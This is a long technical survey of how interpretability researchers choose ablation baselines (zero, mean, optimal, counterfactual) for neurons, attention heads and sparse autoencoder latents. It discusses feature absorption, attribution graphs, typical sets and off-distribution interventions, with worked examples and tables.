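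Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ran zero and mean ablation on single latents in four language models. They examined 548 latent-task pairs in which zero ablation had an appreciable effect, as estimated from the model's gradients. In 213 of these, the latent never fired at the last token of the prompt, so zero ablation left the activation there unchanged. There were no such pairs under mean ablation, because setting an inactive latent to its mean value changes the activation.

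Guo and colleagues also split the estimated effect of zero ablation into two parts. The first is the product of the latent's average activation and the model's average sensitivity to it. The second depends on whether the latent tends to fire when the model is especially sensitive to it. The second part was larger in 17% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, so even a correct average can misrepresent what a rarely active latent does.

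### Where the dictionary puts its zero

Setting all the latents to zero leaves the activation at $b + \epsilon(x)$ rather than zero, or at $b$ if the researcher also drops the error $\epsilon(x)$. If the error stays, the ablation is not total in Li and Janson's sense, because the error still carries information about the input.

The decoder bias often acts as a centre for the activations. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026), the encoder subtracts this bias before computing scores, and the decoder adds it back. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, first subtracts the average token over the training images. Zero in those coordinates is the average token, so zeroing the whole dictionary may come close to mean-ablating the layer.

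A small example shows how much depends on the bias. Suppose an activation is a single number, and is 4, 5 or 6 equally often. All three of these dictionaries reconstruct it perfectly:

| Bias | Directions | Latents when $x=4$ | When $x=5$ | When $x=6$ | Value with all latents off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $+1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | $-1$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | $+1$ and $-1$ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 5 |

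The network is the same in each row, but "off" means an activation of 4 in the first dictionary, 6 in the second and 5 in the third. If training penalises the total activity of the latents, however, it favours the third, whose average activity is 2/3 rather than 1. If the activation were 4 on nine tokens out of ten, the first would have the lowest penalty. The penalty tends to put the off state where the activation usually is, so zero is easier to justify as the default state for these latents than for an arbitrary vector in the residual stream.

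This also makes the off state a statistical default, so it depends on the choice of population. The dictionary's training text determines what is usual, and a researcher's prompts may be quite different. For example, the "is Python" latents are presumably off in most text but on in every prompt of the Python task, where zero would be the unusual value.

### Latents that are often on

Some latents are on much more than 1% of the time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes two that recurred in dictionaries for GPT-2 small. One is on for about 40% of tokens and gets stronger later in the text, and the other is on for about 35% and gets stronger towards the beginning. If they are never on together, one or the other is on for about 75% of tokens. It is then unusual for both to be off, even though zero is the most common value for each.

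The same paper found pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions and suggested tentatively that they were a failure of training. The later experiments by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues make this less likely. They took a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by its dense latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens) from the model's activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents than the original, an effect they did not see when they removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents. The density therefore seems to come from the network, though the researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy blends of sparse ones.

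Most latents that are on for more than 30% of tokens have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Together they represent a position along a line, as in the third row of the table, with one latent for each side of the bias. Some of these lines track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Every token is some distance from the start, so no value on the line represents the absence of a position. If we zero whichever latent is on, the later layers probably receive a different position rather than no position.

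Other pairs seem to indicate the current topic. In a text about the sale of a casino, one latent was on for facts about the casino and the other for the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents distinguished healthcare from press conferences. As with Gallow's light switch, neither state of the pair is the default.

To remove the information along one of these lines, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues set the activation's value along that line to the decoder bias's value there, rather than switching off a single latent. For one pair of latents, this made the model's predictions less uncertain, which suggests that the model uses the line to regulate its confidence. This is a sensible way to ablate such a pair, but the baseline is learned by the dictionary, and nobody has shown that it is neutral for the network.

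### Off because another latent is on

A latent can also be off when the feature it detects is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on tokens beginning with "s". It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can identify that word's first letter. A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Its overlap with that direction is about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

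To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues zeroed latents on "short" and measured how well the model could name its first letter. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" part from that latent's direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

They call this absorption, and trace it to the training penalty. Since "short" always starts with "s", one latent can represent both the word and its first letter, which incurs a smaller penalty than using two. They reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When these fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature fired only alongside another, training produced a latent for the general feature that stayed off whenever the specific one appeared. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they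 tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

Zeroing the "starts with S" latent on "short" changes nothing, because the latent is already zero there. A researcher could easily conclude that the model isn't using the first letter, when it is. Mean ablation would not help, because it would add a little of the "starts with S" direction to a token that already has it. *SAEBench* (2025) also describes partial absorption, in which the general latent fires weakly and other latents supply the rest, so a small activation can be misleading in the same way.

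*HiPACE* (2026) analyses the reverse trade-off, where a general latent such as "fruit" replaces specific ones such as "apple" and "pear". Suppose $k$ specific concepts are present, each has a part of its own of size $\alpha$, and every active latent costs $\lambda$. Using one shared latent saves $(k-1)\lambda$ but adds $k\alpha^2$ to the reconstruction error, so it is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

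With three concepts and $\alpha = 0.5$, the switch comes at $\lambda = 0.375$. Whoever trains the dictionary chooses $\lambda$, so in this idealised model the "apple" latent may be on at a given token in one dictionary and off in another, even though the network and the text are the same.

### Silent latents in circuits and graphs

Marks and colleagues used three baselines in one method. When they had matched prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they took a latent's replacement value from the other prompt. When they had only one prompt, they used zero. To test a finished circuit, they set everything outside it to its mean at the same token position. Their choice seems to have depended more on the data and the test than on any view about a latent's natural state.

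Their circuits needed fewer than 100 nodes to explain most of the model's performance on a grammar task, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. But the nodes included reconstruction errors. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so its performance depended partly on vectors that nobody had interpreted. An error of zero would mean that the dictionary had reconstructed the activation perfectly, so errors have no off state like a latent's.

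Zero plays a deeper role in attribution graphs, which show how the active latents on one prompt lead to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. They add the reconstruction errors back and freeze the attention patterns, so that the direct effects between latents are linear. The effect of a source latent $s$ on a later latent $t$ is then

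$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. This is how much the later latent's score would change if we set the source to zero and held the other sources fixed. The graph therefore has a zero baseline built in, even if nobody runs an ablation.

In this setup, zero also meets Hitchcock's condition that default inputs should produce a default output, which it failed to meet for some ordinary neurons. A latent's score is the sum of the effects flowing into it, so if every source were zero, the score would be zero and the latent would stay off. But the sources can't all be zero on a real prompt, because they include the tokens and the error terms.

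Zero is also a practical baseline because only about a hundred latents are active at each token, out of as many as 30 million in the largest dictionary. The software package *circuit-tracer* therefore computes effects only from non-zero latents, errors and input tokens. With the mean as the baseline, the effect would be $(a_s - \mu_s)w_{s \to t}$, and almost every inactive latent would have to be included in the graph.

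But a latent's inactivity can be part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" latents that are active when a question is about the unknown "Michael Batkin", but that the model suppresses when the question is about a familiar person such as Michael Jordan. An attribution graph for the Jordan prompt leaves these latents out, and zeroing them there has no effect, yet their inactivity helps explain why the model answers. They resemble the absent sentinel in Mill's example. To test their role, a researcher has to activate them, for instance by setting them to their values from the Batkin prompt.

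*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that error terms are specific to one input, so the transcoder version of the model matches the original only on that input. If a researcher zeroes a latent and leaves the later errors fixed, those errors are still the ones from the unablated run. Sometimes the errors also hide most of the computation. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request written in scrambled capitals, but the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes.

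Newer dictionaries reduce this problem slowly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures the fraction of influence from the input to the answer that avoids error nodes. Its method, which lets layers share a budget of 360 active latents per token, raised this fraction by 0.04 over a version with a fixed number of active latents in each layer. The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* suggests that the error may be irreducible.

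### Below zero

Zeroing latents often has clear effects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, zeroing a selected set of latents lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary. The drop was always larger than the average drop from zeroing random latents that fired about as often and as strongly.

Setting a latent to zero can also fail to change a model's answer. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove some biology knowledge from two models. Setting a relevant latent to zero had no noticeable effect on the answer they examined, but setting it to a large enough negative value changed the answer. Other latents, or the reconstruction error, may have still supplied the information the zeroed latent had carried.

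A latent can't be negative on any input, so a negative value is neither typical nor the off state. It pushes the activation opposite to the latent's direction. Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction mattered by applying the same push along the directions of random latents. This worked much worse in one model but about as well in the other, which suggests that part of the effect in the second model was general disruption. Negative values may be useful for suppressing a behaviour, but they are a poor way to measure the latent's contribution.

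### Neurons and heads

Zero is less plausible as a default for neurons than for latents. Some neurons can be off, but ordinary training doesn't encourage this, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Even so, setting most neurons to zero may lose less than one would expect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with MLPs in which only a few neurons stay active at each token. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders routed more of the influence through interpretable units than the neurons did, but another family did not.

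The case for zero as a default state is weakest for attention heads. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so its output is zero only if the vectors it mixes are zero or cancel out. Zeroing a head can also give a misleading picture of later latents. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing one head more than halves the activation of a latent that detects repeated words, while setting the head's output to its mean doesn't reduce it. A researcher could get latents that have an off state by training a dictionary on attention outputs, as Marks and colleagues did. But even with all of those latents off, the decoder bias would still give the attention layer an output.

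## Choosing the baseline by performance instead of typicality

Zero and the mean are both candidates for the state a component is in when nothing special happens. Li and Janson instead ask how well the network could possibly do a task without the component. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with whichever constant reduces performance the least, even if the component never produces that value.

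### The least damaging constant

Damage here means distance from the network's own predictions, not from the right answers, so removing a component that causes mistakes also counts as damage. If a researcher always sets component $A$ to the value $a$, the average loss is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $D$ is a distribution of prompts for the task and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two outputs are. For language models, Li and Janson use the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The optimal constant and its loss gap are

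$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a), \qquad \Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*).$$

No other total ablation, such as zero, mean or resample ablation, can have a smaller loss gap than $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$, and the proof is short. Let $V$ be the replacement value, fixed or random. Because $V$ is independent of the input, the average loss when $V$ happens to equal $a$ is just $g(a)$. The method's loss gap is therefore an average of $g$ over the values that $V$ takes, and an average can't be smaller than the minimum:

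$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_V[g(V)] \ \geq\ g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the prompt.

No formula gives $a^*$ for a real network. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, so their constants are only approximately optimal.

### When the mean is the best constant

The mean is the optimal baseline when later steps depend linearly on the component's activation $a$, the loss is the squared change in the result, and the weight $w$ on the component is independent of $a$.

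If the weight and the activation vary together, the best constant is a weighted mean,

$$c^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2 a]}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

Suppose a head gives 4 on half of the prompts, where its weight is 1, and 6 on the other half, where its weight is 3. The mean is 5, but the best constant is $(4 + 54)/10 = 5.8$, because the same error adds more to the loss on the second half. A different loss can also change the best constant. If the weight is fixed and the loss is the absolute change, the best constant is the median. For a component that gives 0 on nine prompts out of ten and 10 on the tenth, the median is 0 and the mean is 1.

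After a nonlinear step, the best constant may be far from the mean. In the example of the two heads that always agree, the outputs $a$ and $b$ are both 4 or both $-4$, and the logit for "Mary" is $\max(0, b - a)$. Setting the first head to its mean of 0 raises that logit by 4 on half of the prompts, for an average squared change of 8. Resampling raises it by 8 on a quarter of them, for an average squared change of 16. But any constant of 4 or more leaves the logit at 0 on every prompt, whether the head produces that value, as with 4, or never does, as with 1,000.

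### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson want the smallest loss because replacing an activation can do harm in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried about this particular input, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The new value may make the network process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the information in other components and put later steps into states that never occurred in training.

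They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the network lost that information, we would expect it to give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If a researcher instead replaces the component's value with its value on the other input, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Both values are typical, so drawing replacements from ordinary inputs does not prevent spoofing.

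An unusual state isn't necessarily spoofing either. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value usually depends almost entirely on the other neurons in its layer, so nearly every intervention produces a combination the network never reaches by itself. They object to such a state only if it disturbs later computation. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering, the state's rarity would count against it even if later computation didn't change.

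Every total ablation deletes all the information the component carried about the input. Li and Janson therefore attribute the whole difference between another method's loss gap and the optimal one to spoofing. This seems right for the matched heads, since the answers never depended on knowing the first head's value. In general, though, the inference holds only if the best constant doesn't help in a way the component never did.

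Optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing. If a component always gives one of two signals, there may be no value in between that later steps treat as "unknown". Li and Janson suggest fitting several constants and using the best one for each prompt. If two constants nearly restore the model's original performance, the component's contribution amounts to sorting prompts into two classes. This method would suit a head with one output for "John" and another for "Mary", for which no single default seemed plausible.

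Another way to avoid spoofing is to train the network with dropout, which randomly sets components to zero. Later steps then learn to treat zero as a missing component, so zero becomes a default set by training. But this doesn't help to explain a network already trained without dropout. Dropout also tends to spread a network's work over many components, which makes it harder to say what any of them does.

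### Results on the Mary-and-John task

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks on prompts like the one about Mary and John. Their results include:

| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
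| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

On their account, about two-thirds of the damage from mean-ablating the median component is due to spoofing. The average gap shrinks much more, by a factor of nearly 12, so the reduction must be largest among the components that rank as important under mean ablation.

Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as a reference point because changing only the names keeps the replacement fairly consistent with the rest of the prompt. Optimal ablation ranks the components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, but counterfactual ablation's average loss gap is more than eight times as large, even though it removes no more information. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing causes most of counterfactual ablation's loss too. If so, agreement with it is a rather imperfect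 test. Mean ablation's correlation with it, 0.825, is also not much lower than optimal ablation's.

Li and Janson also searched for circuits under optimal ablation, fitting constants for the connections left out. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, they found circuits with 32% less loss than under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling. Under the other methods, automated searches found circuits with 84–85% less loss than the circuit earlier researchers had found by hand, and with fewer connections. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the manual one had only 29% less loss. They argue that careful manual work probably did find the important parts, so a measure that makes the result look poor is probably at fault. That is plausible, though fitted constants could also compensate for parts that a circuit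 leaves out.

In another experiment, Li and Janson removed the subject from sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and then restored parts of the larger GPT-2 XL to see which brought back the answer. Earlier researchers had removed the subject by adding random noise, but Li and Janson used a fitted constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% with noise. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. They chose the constants to make recovery as large as possible, so the low recovery around layers 15 to 23 is better evidence than the high recovery in layers 30 to 34 that their method locates the relevant layers more precisely.

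### How it fared in a benchmark and in later use

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared three baselines for finding circuits. They estimated each connection's effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that activation. They then measured how much the behaviour of the resulting circuits, at a range of sizes, differed from the full model's. For the last row of this table, they instead trained a small network to contain a known circuit and checked how well each method ranked its connections.

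| Test | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names task (0 is best) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names task (0 is best) | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice (0 is best) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Network with a known circuit (1 is best) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that counterfactual ablation works better than mean and optimal ablation, which score similarly. They expected this, because they tested every circuit by filling in the rest of the network with counterfactual activations. Comparison with the known circuit doesn't favour any baseline in this way, and on that test counterfactual ablation came last by a small margin. On a second measure, which rewards finding components that help performance, optimal ablation scored far above mean ablation for GPT-2 small (0.95 against 0.29) but about the same in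 both Qwen tests.

To save computation, Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants before searching for circuits, rather than during the search as Li and Janson had proposed. Even so, the method was too slow for their larger models. A gradient also describes only small changes well, and moving an activation to its optimal constant may be a large change. The results are therefore better evidence about this approximation than about optimal ablation itself.

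*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) fitted constants around existing circuits and tested whether the circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on fewer than 1% of the paper's prompts. With fitted constants, the circuit that researchers had found by hand matched nearly all of the model's correct answers but only 10.0% of its errors. With mean ablation, the circuit matched only slightly more of the errors, 15.2%.

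Mistakes are so rare that they hardly affect the average loss that the constants minimise, but the omitted heads still mattered on the prompts where mistakes occurred. In a separate test with mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues restored 63 combinations of head and token position, and the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. A component can therefore have a small optimal gap and still be important on some prompts.

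### What works and what a part is for

Proper function is another standard that doesn't depend on what usually happens, but a researcher can apply it only if they already know what the component is supposed to do. Optimal ablation only requires the researcher to specify a task and a loss, because its standard is how well the rest of the network works.

Suppose a shop measures how much its assistant contributes by comparing sales with the assistant to sales with the most useful printed notice it could put up instead. This comparison is fair if the shop wants to know what it gains by answering each customer individually, even though a notice is neither a typical assistant nor a properly functioning one.

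It would be a mistake to call the optimal constant the component's normal state, because the constant can change with the task, and for the matched heads infinitely many constants are equally good. Mueller and colleagues mention a contrasting reason to prefer counterfactual activations, which is that a component would really take those values. This matters when a researcher wants to compare what happened with what could have happened on another prompt, but it matters less when the question is whether the network needs the component's information, since any constant removes that information completely.

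### When the constant does the component's work

The main objection to optimal ablation is that the chosen constant may compensate for the loss that the ablation is supposed to measure. Suppose a component outputs 1 when the answer is "John" and 0 when it is "Mary", and the network uses this output to answer. The network also has an unused backup that could work out the answer from other heads, but it switches on only when the component outputs at least 10. Setting the component to 10 preserves every answer, so the optimal gap is zero. This correctly describes what the network could do without the component's information, but the component determined every answer the network gave before the ablation.

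Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the network did not use before. They think a network is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste computation. But their own test case, the Mary-and-John circuit, has some redundancy. Zhang and colleagues explain that it has backup heads that copy names when a researcher ablates the heads that usually do so.

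Compensation also occurs with other kinds of ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later components adjust to an ablation, so that the behaviour partly survives and the ablated component looks less important than it was. It places zero, mean and resample ablation on a single scale by how far each shifts the component's signal. Compensation is especially likely to hide a component's importance under optimal ablation, because that method selects the constant that best preserves the behaviour.

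Optimal ablation also cannot recover the steady contributions that mean ablation misses. Since the optimal gap is never larger than the mean gap, a component whose mean gap is zero must also have an optimal gap of zero on the same prompts. The latents that represent "is Python" would still be missing from an explanation based only on Python prompts.

How well a network could do without a component also depends on how much we let it adapt. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compares removing parts of a trained sequence-labelling network with training a new network without them. On real genetic data, accuracy fell by 0.292 when the parts were removed after training and by 0.018 when the network was retrained without them. The second drop was smaller partly because the retrained network could get the missing context from its normalization layers. Li and Janson rule out retraining because they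 want to explain the network they have. That reason also counts against choosing a constant that works only by activating a mechanism the network never uses.

One safeguard is to fit the constant again, restricted to the range of values that the component takes on ordinary prompts. In the backup example, this would rule out 10, and the loss would reappear. For the matched heads, it would still allow 4, and the gap would stay at zero. The check would show whether a small gap depends on a value outside that range, but it can't detect a backup that responds to values within it.

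## Whether the mean activation is a typical state

The argument for mean ablation depends on a component's mean activation being typical. Researchers sometimes write as if this were true by definition. For example, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), a study of grammar in language models, describes mean ablation as giving a unit "the value it typically takes" for grammatical sentences.

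"Typical" can mean several things even for a single neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on four prompts, 2 on three, and 10 on the other three. Its mode (most common value) is 1, its median (middle value) is 2, and its mean is 4, which is not its activation on any of the prompts. Most ablations replace a whole vector, though, and the mean of many vectors can be much less typical than the mean of many numbers.

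### Almost nothing is near the average

*Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) uses a US Air Force study to introduce the problem. In the study, Gilbert Daniels looked for the average man. None of the 4,063 men was within 30% of the average on all ten body measurements.

Activations have far more than ten dimensions. Take a vector of 768 numbers, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, and suppose that each number varies independently around 0 in a bell curve with variance 1. The squared distance between a sample and the mean is then a sum of 768 squares that average 1 each, so the distance itself is about

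$$\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7.$$

This distance varies little from sample to sample. *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on statistical computing, gives its standard deviation as about 0.71 whatever the number of dimensions. About 99.7% of samples therefore lie in a thin shell between 25.6 and 29.8 from the mean. The mean itself, at distance 0, is about 39 standard deviations below the typical distance.

The probability density is highest at the mean, more than $10^{166}$ times higher than in the shell, but samples fall in the shell because it has so much more volume. Statisticians call the region where samples fall the typical set. *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020) defines it as the points whose log density is close to the average log density. According to the same post, the effect is weaker in low dimensions. With 10 dimensions, a typical set that covers 97% of samples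 still includes the point of highest density, but with 100 dimensions even one that covers 99% does not.

Whether the mean is normal depends on which of Halpern and Hitchcock's senses of "normal" we use. The mean vector is statistically normal, since it is both the mean and the mode. But it is not characteristic of its kind, because it lies at the centre, while every sample is about 27.7 away from it.

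One defense of the mean is that it is a prototype, which can represent a group without belonging to it. This has some merit, because mean ablation changes an activation less than resampling does. Two samples are usually about $\sqrt{2 \times 768} \approx 39.2$ apart, and each is closer to the mean than to the other. But the network learned to process vectors in the shell, and it may process the mean differently.

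Real activations are also less extreme than this example because their coordinates are correlated. If ten directions hold nearly all of the variance, the mean is only about as unusual as it would be in ten dimensions. Later layers also read the whole residual stream rather than one component's output. Suppose the stream is the sum of 24 independent, equally variable outputs, one for each attention layer and MLP block in GPT-2 small. Setting one output to its mean reduces the stream's usual distance from its centre from 135.8 to 132.9, a drop of less than one standard deviation (3.5). Setting twelve to their means reduces it to 96.0, a drop of more than eleven standard deviations.

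On this simple model, mean-ablating one component leaves the residual stream in a fairly ordinary state, but mean-ablating everything outside a circuit leaves it in an unusual one. The network can still work in that state, as García-Carrasco and colleagues' reduced GPT-2 small shows.

### Two good states with a bad average

A small network shows how an average can fail. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use it to study a different intervention, but their weights also allow us to calculate what happens to a plain mean. The network reads four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and computes the score

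$$s = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) + \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5) + \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

Each of the three terms is the output of one unit, and a positive score means that the input belongs to class A. Two natural states belong to class A:

| State | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[1, 0, 1, 0]$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $[0, 1, 1, 0]$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
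| Their average, $[0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean scores 0, so the network does not put it in class A. Each natural state pushes one unit past its threshold, but the mean pushes neither past. The mean scores exactly 0 only if the two states are equally common. If the first state made up 60% of the class, the mean would score 0.05 and the network would still assign it to class A, but its score would be only a fifth of the lowest natural score.

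This example counts against the common idea that an intervention is safe if the resulting state lies in the convex hull of normal states. The hull contains every weighted average of those states, including their mean, and here the mean does not behave normally.

In the paper's own example, the researchers add the difference between the class A mean and the class B mean to two natural class B states. This difference is $[0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5]$. It moves both states into class A, with scores of 0.5 and 0.25. The first gets its score entirely from the third unit, which is silent on every natural state. Grant and colleagues call such a unit a hidden pathway, because it affects the answer only when someone intervenes. (The second gets its score from the first unit, which a natural class A state also uses.)

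They add that the flip disappears if we project the altered states onto the convex hull of class A, and take this to confirm that the flip depended on leaving the natural states. That inference seems weak, because both altered states project onto the class A average, $[0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]$, which would score 0 no matter how we arrived at it.

A network with three units proves only that such failures are possible. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* provides evidence that they need not happen in real networks. In four language models, it sets the one or two neurons that matter most for judging a statement true or false to values between those they take on a true statement and on its false partner. It then measures how much later components contribute to the verdict. These contributions followed roughly a straight line, whereas the score in the small network falls from 0.25 to 0 and then rises to 0.5 as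 we move from one class A state to the other. Lines fitted at the two ends and the midpoint predicted the contributions at the quarter points with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

In that experiment, a midpoint value therefore had about a midpoint effect, as a researcher who uses the mean would hope. But the experiment averaged only two values of one or two neurons. A whole vector averaged over hundreds of prompts can fall between thresholds in many more ways.

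### When an unnatural state does harm

An off-distribution state is an internal state that the network does not reach on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods produce such states in language models: adding a difference between two means, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation to swap between prompts. In each case, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods invalid. The result is only indirect evidence about mean ablation, which is not one of the three methods.

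Replacement values from real prompts can still produce unnatural states. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this. Our two matched heads always give the same output, so resampling only one of them produces an impossible pair.

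An unnatural state can still be harmless. If the next layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and a change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh,$$

and the next layer computes the same result as before. Later computation can also ignore a change for other reasons, for example if it depends only on whether a number is positive, or above a threshold that the component always exceeds. The mean may be quite unlike any natural activation in such cases, but the difference is in something the network does not use.

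Whether a change is harmful also depends on the researcher's claim. An answer that comes through a hidden pathway matters if the claim is that the network normally uses a direction, but may not matter if the claim is only that the direction can control the answer. A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend their small network with a third class and a context signal. One altered state gives class A when the signal is 0.7 but the third class when it is 0.8, even though no natural state gives the third class at 0.8. An experiment that used only weak signals would miss the hidden pathway's effect.

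As a partial remedy, they train the intervention to keep the altered activations close to natural ones. In a Llama model, this made the activations more natural without making the intervention less accurate. But the training target is an average of natural activations that share the intended properties, so this training would not help in their own small network, where the average of the class A states is the state that fails.

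### Right answers through planted pathways

Researchers usually can't tell whether an intervention worked through a hidden pathway, because nobody knows which pathways a real network has. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models. The two main tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun and choosing "he" or "she" for a person. The planted pathways are inactive on every ordinary prompt in the benchmark. For each of about 1.4 million interventions, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and see whether the answer changed.

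They first tested whether distance from natural activations identifies the interventions that gave the expected answer for the wrong reason, and found that it did not. They scored each measure by how often it ranks a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and a related local measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Successes that relied on a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger such a pathway, whereas changing the answer through the network's own mechanism often takes a larger change.

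This counts against the idea that a baseline is safe if it is close to natural activations, though the benchmark does not include mean ablation. Liu and Chen got better results from a test further along in the network, which restricts each later neuron to the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. A variant that also compares combinations of neurons with natural ones did better in most cases.

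In the same test on models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of the standard interventions' successes depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. But when Liu and Chen ran the test on models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of the cases where only the combination of activations was unnatural. The matched heads are such a case, so the low rate in ordinary models doesn't rule out failures like the one in the matched heads.

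Optimised interventions need particular care. Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of the search's successes depended mainly on those pathways. Optimal ablation is also a search, so it carries a similar risk.

### How telling is a cosine of 0.999?

Some researchers have compared a mean with natural activations and found nothing unusual. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked language models how confident they were in an answer. They found that in Gemma 3 27B, the line break just after the answer holds information about confidence that the model later uses in its report. Replacing the residual stream at that position with its mean over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials partly disrupted the reports.

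Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the replacement was too unusual by measuring its cosine similarity to the original activation (1 means the two vectors point the same way). The mean scored 0.999, and the middle 90% of pairs of natural activations at the same position scored between 0.998 and 1.000. The lengths were also similar. They conclude that all their interventions stayed within natural variation. Their figures support this for mean ablation but not for the stronger of their two main steering interventions, which scored between 0.992 and 0.995.

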